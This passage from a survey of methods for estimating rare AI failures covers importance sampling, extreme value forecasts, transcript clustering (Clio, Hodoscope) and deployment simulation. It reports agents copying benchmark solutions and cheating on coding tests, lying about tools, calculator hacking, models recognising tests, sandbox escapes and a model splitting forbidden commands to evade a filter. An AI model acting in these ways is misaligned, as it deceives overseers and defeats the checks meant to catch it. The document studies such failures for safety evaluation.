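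Their importance sampling changed the prompts instead of the model. It searched for prompts that made the chosen token more likely, drew more prompts of that kind, and reweighted the results. Activation extrapolation ran the model on ordinary prompts, fitted a probability distribution to its internal activations, and calculated how often that distribution would produce the token. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, too few for plain sampling to produce even one case on average at these rates. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates.

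Extrapolation still has the advantage of not needing to find a prompt that causes a failure. If a backdoor's trigger is a long secret phrase, a search is unlikely to come close to it, so importance sampling would give an estimate near zero. But extrapolation relies on the fitted distribution staying accurate far beyond the data, and it would also miss a backdoor that leaves no trace in activations on ordinary prompts.

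### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to the responses of full-sized chat models. They estimated the probability of failure for one prompt at a time.

They began by showing that checking only one response per request can miss harmful answers. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful answer in each model's single most likely response with the share that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random responses.

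| Model | Most likely response | At least one of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of responses sampled also affects which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B in small samples, but more when the researchers sampled over 1,000 responses to each request.

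Errors by the judge, a small language model that decided which responses were harmful, could inflate the figures in the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of requests even for a model that never failed. The judge's error rate on Olmo's responses was probably lower than that, because wrongly flagging about one harmless response in 50,000 would be enough to produce all of Olmo's 17.9%. The error rate could still be higher on the other models, whose refusals are worded differently.

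To build the altered model, Angell and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs instead of retraining it. They found a direction in the activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removed it so that the model refused less often. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also makes the altered model less like the target, so the weights vary more. To keep the models close, the researchers can mix the two models' probabilities for every token, or write only the first few tokens with the altered model and let the target finish the response. If the target finishes the response, the weight depends only on those first few tokens, because the later tokens' probabilities cancel.

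They chose the strength of each adjustment with the cross-entropy method, which uses weighted failures from a trial run to find the settings that would have made those failures most probable. They did this on a tenth of the requests and then used a single altered model for every request.

With 1,000 weighted responses per request, most estimates came close to those from 10,000 plain responses. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 responses can measure a probability of around one in 10,000. They found similar reductions for sycophancy and hallucination in two of the models, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

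One in 10,000 is also about the limit of what they could check. A single failure among 10,000 plain responses is consistent with any probability from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. They also excluded from the comparison every request for which plain sampling found no failure. A request with a true probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and when it is, plain sampling usually overestimates its probability tenfold. Some of their estimates are far smaller. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate is five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm.

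Such low estimates also don't reliably indicate what users will see, because rewording a request can greatly change the probability. The researchers had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target model. The request with the estimate of five in a trillion had a rewording with a probability of about one in 670. On Llama 3.1 8B, rewording a question about spreading xenophobia raised the probability from about one in eight million to 28%. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance, but ordinary sampling of new responses confirmed the general result. With 100 responses to each of 100 requests, the original wording drew at least one harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B on 11% of requests, and the worst rewording did so on 61%.

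### Failures that the altered model doesn't produce

An altered model can miss a kind of failure. In the earlier example, suppose it gives answer B only once in 100,000 responses instead of 2% of the time. Answer B then has a weight of 4. In 199 runs out of 200, the 500 draws contain no copy of answer B, so the estimate comes only from answer A and is about six in 100,000, while the true probability is ten in 100,000. In the remaining run, one copy of answer B raises the estimate to about 80 times the true probability.

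The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over all the runs is correct. But a developer makes one run, and its estimate will almost certainly be too low. The estimate will also look reliable, because the weights of the 90 copies of answer A are all alike and imply a standard error of about 10%. If the altered model never gives answer B, the estimate is too low even on average.

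Mixing in some of the target's probabilities at every token prevents a failure the target can produce from having a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can still be too low for the failure to be sampled in practice. With an equal mixture, a 50-token failure that the altered model would never write could have as little as 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, times its probability in the target.

Steering a model to refuse less should reveal harmful answers that refusals were preventing, but there is no obvious reason it would reveal a failure with a different cause, such as a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code. More generally, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the altered distribution must cover every region where failures occur, and that building it usually takes the information the method is meant to supply. They add that importance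 sampling deliberately produces many failures, which may be unacceptable if a failure during testing does real damage. Using several altered models, made in different ways, would reduce the risk of missing a kind of failure. If adding one raised the estimate a lot, the earlier estimate had left out some failures.

### Extrapolating between models

A developer can estimate the target model's failure rate by extrapolation, without importance weights. This takes a series of models between the target and a failure-prone version, made for example by steering at several strengths. The developer measures the failure rate by plain sampling in the models that fail often, then extends the trend to the target.

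Suppose the fully altered model fails in 10% of responses, a model three quarters of the way from the target model to the altered one fails in 1%, and a model halfway between them fails in 0.1%. Each step towards the target divides the failure rate by ten, so extrapolating two more steps gives a forecast of one failure in 100,000 responses for the target. Measuring the halfway model's failure rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 responses, while measuring the target's rate directly to the same precision would take about ten million.

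The forecast depends on the trend continuing where nobody has measured it. Suppose the target also fails for another reason, once in 10,000 responses, however strongly the developer steers. The halfway model's rate is then 0.11% instead of 0.1%, which is only one standard error higher with 100,000 responses, but the target's true rate is 11 times the forecast. Importance sampling and extrapolation between models can therefore both miss failures that the alteration doesn't make more common.

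### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among the prompts a deployed model will receive from the probabilities for prompts in a much smaller test set. They use extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. By its central theorem, the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls off exponentially.

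Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability pᵢ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −log(−log pᵢ), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The forecast score for the highest of n prompts is −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−score)).

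In the example below, the top 1% of 1,000 test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% reach one in a thousand. The line through these two points has a ≈ −3.3 and b ≈ −13.3.

| Share of prompts | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, measured | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000, measured | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000, forecast | 3.5 | −1.24 | 3% |
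| 1 in 100,000, forecast | 1.7 | −0.55 | 18% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −log p, where p is the failure probability of the prompt most likely to fail. The developer has seen no prompt that fails more than about once in 1,000 attempts, but should expect one of the first 100,000 prompts from users to fail about once in six attempts.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with a specific sentence containing harmful information, using the models' token probabilities instead of sampling responses. They also tested whether 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power or resisting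 shutdown.

The next table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last column shows the error of a simpler forecast that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

| What they forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
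| Share of prompts likely to draw out a key harmful word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that the harmful sentence appears at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The normal curve does badly because ordinary prompts determine its shape. An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of 50, but the probabilities of the exact sentence were often tiny, so the absolute errors were below 0.02. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. Errors were smaller for misaligned choices mainly because those probabilities were already large.

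A model can give the same harmful information in many ways, so the probability of one sentence isn't the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability in deployment were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test set. When no test prompt elicited the term half of the time but some deployment prompt did, the forecasts correctly predicted this in 75% of cases.

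Sampling also adds a bias, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. If all 10,000 prompts had a true probability of 1%, estimating each from 100 responses would give a highest estimate of around 7%. The researchers estimated the "actual" deployment values the same way, so comparing predictions with them wouldn't reveal the bias. A developer can remove the bias by sampling the top prompts again and using only the new responses.

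Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the probabilities with less computation, and Angell and colleagues used a version of it. They used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict how bad the worst request in the other 70% would be, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the 70% had closely related rewordings among those already measured. Their prediction also didn't extrapolate, since it used the distribution of the measured values without fitting a line to its tail.

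### Whether the tail keeps its shape

Jones and colleagues made forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of prompts, but nobody has enough prompts to check. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in deployment would mean extending a line six orders of magnitude beyond the ten points it was fitted to.

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out which conditions make the forecast too high or too low. Three effects matter most:

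- Fitting a line to the top ten of a random sample tends to give a forecast that is too high, even when the tail really is straight. This errs on the side of safety.
- If the tail curves, the line misses it. Tails that fall off faster than an exponential make the forecast higher still, and those that fall off more slowly make it lower.
- If the test set happens to contain no example of a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast can be far too low.

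The excess in the first case fits the earlier results, in which only 34% of forecasts for the harmful sentence were too low. The curve is harder to deal with, because even a normal distribution, whose maximum tends towards the Gumbel type, has a tail that is still curved at any realistic sample size. When Schwarzer and Niekum examined several scores on a million real chatbot conversations, the shape of the tail varied greatly with the score and the size of the test set.

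The most dangerous case is a test set that lacks a kind of prompt found in deployment. Suppose one prompt in 33,000 uses a trick that always causes the failure. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 3% chance of containing one, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain three on average. In the earlier example, the line would still forecast a worst probability of 18%, but the true figure would almost certainly be 100%. The ten highest scores can't reveal this, because none comes from a prompt of that kind.

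The forecast estimates the level that one prompt in n exceeds. It also isn't an upper limit, because the highest of n prompts lies above that level about 63% of the time.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide a pool of tasks into a small test set and a larger "deployment" set, forecast the worst scores in the larger set from the smaller one, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. This training alone often made models predictable by making them fail more, so they blocked any update that would raise the risk on a task. They tested the method on a language model told to keep a password secret and on a program that navigates a grid with hazards. Forecasts for new tasks improved substantially in both cases, and performance on the main task didn't decline. Both experiments included the rare, dangerous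 kind of task in the training pools, so they provide little evidence about kinds of failure the developer hasn't thought of.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Eshra and colleagues estimate the failure rate over a distribution of prompts, without access to the model's internals. Their method, RARETRAP, uses subset simulation, a technique that engineers developed in 2001 to estimate how often structures fail. It breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. It needs a severity score, such as the length of the response, and works as follows:

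1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score the responses.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores becomes the first threshold, which about 10% of all prompts exceed.
3. Make a series of small random changes to each of the 100 prompts, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. This produces 900 new prompts that also exceed it.
4. Raise the threshold to the level that the top 10% of the current 1,000 prompts reach, and repeat until that level counts as a failure.

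If there are m sets of prompts in total and a share s of the last set are failures, the estimated failure probability is 0.1^(m−1) × s.

The small changes are possible because the prompts are artificial. RARETRAP turns 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens, and changing the numbers slightly changes some of the tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning effort, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the fourth set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, the figure quoted earlier. The estimate took 3,700 responses, and plain sampling would have found about one failure on average in that many.

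If the prompts in each set were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be about 17%. The real error is larger, because prompts made by changing the same ancestor resemble one another. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds only 900 responses, so estimating a probability of one in a million would take about 5,500.

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in only four configurations, running it five times in each. In all four, RARETRAP's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons and say that much lower estimates remain unvalidated.

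Two of their other results suggest errors of up to a factor of two, even for fairly common failures. They estimated that Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 exceeds 20,000 tokens on 0.93% of prompts, but exceeds 100,000 on 1.5%. For Qwen3-14B, the estimates were 0.39% at 20,000 tokens and 0.76% at 32,768. Any response that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the true rate can't rise with the threshold. Either sampling error caused the increases, or the two runs for each model used different random versions of the prompt generator.

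The method also needs a score that rises gradually as prompts get closer to causing a failure. Response length works as a score for overlong responses, because a prompt that leads to 2,000 tokens may be close to one that leads to 20,000. A backdoor with a secret trigger has no near misses, so the stages would have no intermediate scores to move through. Tied scores can cause problems even with response length. In one test on Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, and RARETRAP used 5,500 responses without producing an estimate.

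### Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000

Some failures are easy to define and concentrated on recognisable inputs, like the juggling errors that Kim and colleagues traced mostly to one fraction. A developer can measure the rate of such failures with fewer than the 10 million responses that plain sampling takes by applying importance sampling to prompts, which means testing the difficult inputs more often than they naturally occur and then weighting their results down to correct for it.

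Concentrating a test on inputs known to fail more often shrinks it less than one might expect, because some failures occur elsewhere. Suppose 2% of problems contain the difficult fraction and produce 82% of the failures. The best plan devotes about 23% of the test to these problems and needs 3 million responses in all, less than a fourfold reduction. The developer still has to find the other 18% of failures by plain sampling from the remaining 98% of problems. If a share u of failures is scattered in this way, no plan can shrink the test by more than a factor of about 1/u. A hundredfold reduction would require known groups of inputs to account for 99% of failures.

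The developer must also find out which inputs are difficult. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, seeing 30 failures takes 3 million responses, as many as the improved test itself. A weaker model that fails more often on the same problems could reveal the pattern with fewer responses, if the same inputs cause trouble for both models. If they don't, the weights still keep the estimate unbiased, as long as the test includes enough of the other inputs.

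Measuring very rare failures requires an extremely reliable checker. If the true failure rate is one in 100,000 and the checker also wrongly marks one correct answer in 100,000 as a failure, the measured rate will be twice the true one. A program that compares two numbers can be that reliable, but a language model judging whether an answer is harmful probably can't.

### Choosing between the methods

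The table compares the methods by what they estimate, what they require, and how far researchers have checked them.

| Method | Estimates | Access needed | Smallest probability checked | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts (Wu and Hilton) | Rate over many prompts | Model weights | About 1 in a billion, in very small models | The search finds every important kind of failing prompt |
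| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Rate over many prompts | Activations | The same, with larger errors | The fitted distribution holds in the far tail |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Failure probability of one prompt | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000 | The altered model produces every important kind of failure |
| Extreme value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Worst prompt among many | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | The worst of about 90,000 prompts | The tail keeps its shape and the test set contains every important kind of prompt |
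| RARETRAP (Eshra and colleagues) | Rate over artificial prompts | Responses only | Four comparisons with plain sampling; lowest estimate about 1 in 4,300 | Severity rises gradually towards failure |

An outside auditor who can only send prompts and read responses is limited to RARETRAP or to a forecast based on repeated sampling. A developer with access to the weights can combine methods, for example by using steered importance sampling to score each prompt and an extreme value forecast to predict the worst of a larger set of prompts. Errors in the scores then carry over into the forecast. If the altered model misses a kind of failure, the prompts that cause it will have low scores and won't be among the ten that determine the forecast.

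All of these methods require the developer to define the failure in advance, as a particular token or sentence, a judge's verdict, or a severity score with a threshold. A developer who had used them to measure harmful chemistry answers would have learned nothing about calculator hacking. Outlier screening needs no such definition, so it can find the first example of an unforeseen failure. The developer can then use that example to define the failure and estimate its rate.

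## 2024 to 2026: searching large collections of transcripts for unforeseen behaviour

Developers usually have to find the first example of an unforeseen failure in transcripts of what a model has already done. A large developer has millions of these, no list of what to look for, and few people to read them. At 200 conversations a day, one person would need about 20 years to read a million. Language models can read that many, but a model judging transcripts against a list of known failures will mostly find those failures. Anomaly detectors for single outputs flag far more harmless transcripts than real failures. Since 2024, researchers have tried to reduce the reading by grouping similar transcripts, so that a person can check a few from each group.

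### Grouping conversations by subject

Anthropic built a tool for this and described it in *Clio* (2024). Clio shows analysts what people use an AI assistant for without showing them the conversations:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user set. Its instructions are to leave out personal details.
2. A second model turns one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
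3. The k-means algorithm puts conversations with similar embeddings into clusters.
4. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a summary. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from "Writing assistance" down to help with writing a dark comedy.
5. A last model grades each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from such summaries.

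An analyst can also colour the clusters by size, growth rate or safety classifier score. A cluster that has doubled in a month is a sensible place to start reading.

This process can easily miss small groups of conversations. A summary of three people's conversations might identify them, so there is good reason for a privacy-protecting tool to have a minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 100 and the collection contains a million conversations, no behaviour rarer than one in 10,000 can have its own cluster. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only ten times, too few to form a cluster even if all ten were nearly identical. Reaching the minimum would take ten million conversations.

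Removing the minimum might not be enough, because k-means often splits a large ordinary group in half instead of isolating a small unusual one. Ten failures in an ordinary cluster of 1,000 conversations would get their own cluster only if they were more than about eight standard deviations from the rest, by the same calculation as for poisoned images.

If the ten conversations stay in the ordinary cluster, the cluster's summary will probably not mention them. If the model writing the summary reads 50 of the 1,000 conversations, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten are among them. Even if some are, the model's task is to describe what the conversations have in common.

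A search for misbehaviour also needs a description of what the model did in each conversation. If Clio groups conversations by what the user asked for, a reply that conceals an error in a spreadsheet goes into the same cluster as correct replies about spreadsheets, and failures of one kind end up scattered over hundreds of clusters.

### Hodoscope: comparing what agents do

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, group the actions of AI agents and look for kinds of action that are more common in one set of transcripts than in others. The sets can come from different models working on the same tasks, or from one model working on different tasks. The method has five steps:

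1. Split each transcript into actions. An action is one use of a tool, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. Have a language model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summary leaves out the names of files and programs, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get similar summaries.
3. Turn each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, then use t-SNE, an algorithm that keeps similar items close together, to place all the actions on a flat map.
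4. Estimate how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
5. Have a person read a few actions from the areas with the largest surplus and decide whether anything is wrong.

For group g and a point p on the map, the surplus is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − the average of f(p) over the other groups,

where f is the smoothed density of a group's actions. Hodoscope can also put the actions in a reading order. It multiplies a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already chosen, and takes the action with the highest result next. The distance keeps the reader from seeing fifty near-copies of the same action.

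The method found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that removes code from a software project and asks an agent to write it again. The project's history was still available, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. On the map, actions that searched the history stood out for one model, MiniMax-M2.5. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

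Four other models' scores fell by about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has 16 tasks and that each of these models solved two fewer. That drop could be partly due to chance. The evidence of copying is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5, which went from solving eight tasks to three while its average running time nearly quadrupled.

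Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered two known problems. The model iQuest-Coder-V1 had used project history in a similar way on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and GPT-5 had cheated on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks have no honest solution. Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of reading and at most 12 actions.

They measured the saving by counting how many actions a person would have to read to reach the first clear case of misbehaviour. The last column shows the result when Hodoscope used only the density of the group's own actions, without subtracting that of the other groups.

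| Benchmark | Share of the group's actions affected | Random order | Hodoscope | Hodoscope without the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 4 | 62 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups helped only on ImpossibleBench, where the misbehaviour was rarest. On the other two, reading from the densest parts of the group's own map worked about as well as comparing groups.

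On SWE-bench, leaving out the summaries raised the number of actions to read from 3 to 31. Switching to cheaper language models made little difference to the results. With the default models, processing 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that price, a million sessions of 200 actions each would cost about $590,000.

Zhong and colleagues compared Hodoscope with HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, which they used to find actions that fitted none of the other groups' clusters. HDBSCAN needed 4 actions on Commit0, 20 on ImpossibleBench and 87 on SWE-bench, even though they chose its minimum cluster size knowing the answers. The best minimum was 128 on Commit0, 256 on ImpossibleBench and 2 on SWE-bench, so someone without the answers would have had little idea which to use. HDBSCAN also gave high scores to isolated oddities, while Hodoscope favours unusual actions that a group repeats.

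That preference limits how rare a failure can be. Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, and they tested nothing rarer than 1.1% of actions. A rough calculation suggests where the limit lies. Suppose two groups have n actions each, and ordinary actions cover a round map evenly. With Hodoscope's default smoothing, the number of identical new actions that would raise Δ by three standard deviations at one spot is about

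2.2 × n^0.3.

For 4,000 actions per group, this is 27 actions, or one in 150. For a million actions per group, it is about 140, or one in 7,000. Fewer would be enough in an otherwise empty part of the map. But a person who scans the whole map will see some surpluses of three standard deviations by chance, so the real limit is probably higher. Failures at a rate of one in 100,000 would account for only ten actions in a million.

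### The other groups as the null model

Hodoscope uses the other groups to define what is normal, as a null model would, although it doesn't calculate p-values. Δ is therefore zero for a failure that is equally common in every group. If every model had copied code from the Commit0 history as often as MiniMax-M2.5 did, the comparison would not have revealed the copying, even though the benchmark would have been worthless for all of them. A calibration set that contains the failure causes the same problem.

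This is a serious limitation for a developer who compares a new model with its predecessor, since two models with similar training are likely to share many faults. Choosing different groups to compare can sometimes reveal these faults. For example, if a model cheats on one benchmark because of a flaw in that benchmark, comparing its actions there with those on other benchmarks should make the cheating stand out. But no choice of groups will reveal a fault that every available model shows on every kind of task.

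Hodoscope also highlights harmless differences between groups, such as when one model tends to look for bugs in a different way. The reader has to decide which differences count as misbehaviour.

A language model can't yet be trusted to make that decision when the failure is new. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which iQuest-Coder-V1 searched the project history for the solution. Claude rated the action unsuspicious, calling it "a routine investigation step". After they described the exploit, Claude recognised it immediately.

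Giving a judge examples of a newly discovered failure can make it better or worse. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the judge's instructions on ImpossibleBench, GPT-4.1's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.71. GPT-5.4-mini was a much better judge without the examples, but adding them lowered its AUROC from 0.97 to 0.93 and its recall at a 5% false positive rate from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

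### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Clio and Hodoscope need transcripts of the model under examination, and before release a developer has few realistic ones. Williams and colleagues produce them by replaying old conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
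2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model grade the responses for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. Freeze the forecasts and the grading instructions. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the rates.

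They used about 1.3 million conversations from four OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March, before the model's release, and replaced it on 20 April, after the release, once they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real rates on 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind. The tests on earlier models were retrospective.

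The main result is how often the simulation correctly predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For prohibited content such as hate or extremism, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

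The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

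OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, whereas assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

The simulation came closer to the real rate than that simple assumption did for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance how much each rate will change, so can't choose the better method for each kind.

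The advantage over OpenAI's existing test is also less certain than it first appeared. In the blind analysis, the simulation forecast the rate better in eight of nine categories (p = 0.006). Williams and colleagues then corrected a mistake that had made the existing test look worse. After the correction, the simulation was better in six of nine (p = 0.047), and they no longer treat the result as confirmed.

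Most of the large errors should be fixable. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the misbehaviour rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. The replay system therefore differed from the real one in ways that affected behaviour. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### What the replay can find

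Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic during this period. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have revealed it in time. But it was easy to find, because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, according to OpenAI.

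The hypothesis registered before the GPT-5.4 audit was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of real responses. The audit found none, which supports the hypothesis if the audit was as sensitive as assumed.

Researchers can measure known behaviours at lower rates than they can rule out unknown ones. OpenAI puts the limit for measurement at about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues say that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest importance sampling, but note that it wouldn't help with failures that old conversations can't trigger, such as misuse of a tool that only the new model has.

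The sample is also limited to people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, coding agents, and conversations with attached files. Replaying more conversations from the sample would not reveal a failure that occurs only in an excluded category.

Agents are harder to replay than chats because their actions change things. An unreleased model that could send real messages or delete real files might do the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' replies. At first, a model comparing a simulated session with a real one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the simulator got access to the original session,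 the code as it stood at the time, and a database of past replies.

Outside auditors can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's conversations. That is accurate enough to show which failures are common, but the collection is much too small to find very rare ones.

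A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Replaying real conversations makes a test harder to recognise, which adding more artificial tests wouldn't do. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations, close to its 5.4% for real ones. Models' recognition of tests seems to be a growing problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

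### Rates from training and internal use

Developers can also search transcripts from a model's training and from its use by their own staff. In recent system cards, Anthropic treats automated monitoring of internal use and a review of training data as separate evidence about a model's alignment. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it combined reviews of internal transcripts and monitoring during training with outside testing and studies of the models' internal workings.

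Some of the behaviours in these reports are very rare. In internal use, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and then concealed it at a rate of less than 0.001%. The website allthings.how reports that Claude Opus 4.7 evaded a filter in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model), for example by splitting up a forbidden command so that the filter wouldn't recognise it.

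The two figures use different units. For an agent that produces 200 completions per session, 0.01% of completions could mean about 2% of sessions.

By the rule of three, 300,000 interactions with no cases are enough to show that a rate is below 0.001%. Showing this takes more interactions once cases have turned up. For example, ten cases in two million interactions would give an estimate of 0.0005% and an upper bound of 0.00085%.

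Tests designed to provoke a failure produce much higher rates. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems), most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The drop shows real improvement in these scenarios, but 3.1% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would escape in ordinary use, where it seldom has so much to gain from escaping.

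The most recent cards give broad conclusions based on all this evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, gives the overall assessment that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low. Transcript reviews can support that conclusion only for behaviour that is common enough to appear in the transcripts and that the reviewer recognises.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

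Collecting more transcripts reduces the sampling error in a measured rate, but not the error caused by an unreliable judge. The usual confidence interval shows how much sampling error remains, but doesn't include the judge's errors.

If a failure occurs at a true rate p, and the judge has recall r and false positive rate f, then on average

measured rate = rp + f(1 − p).

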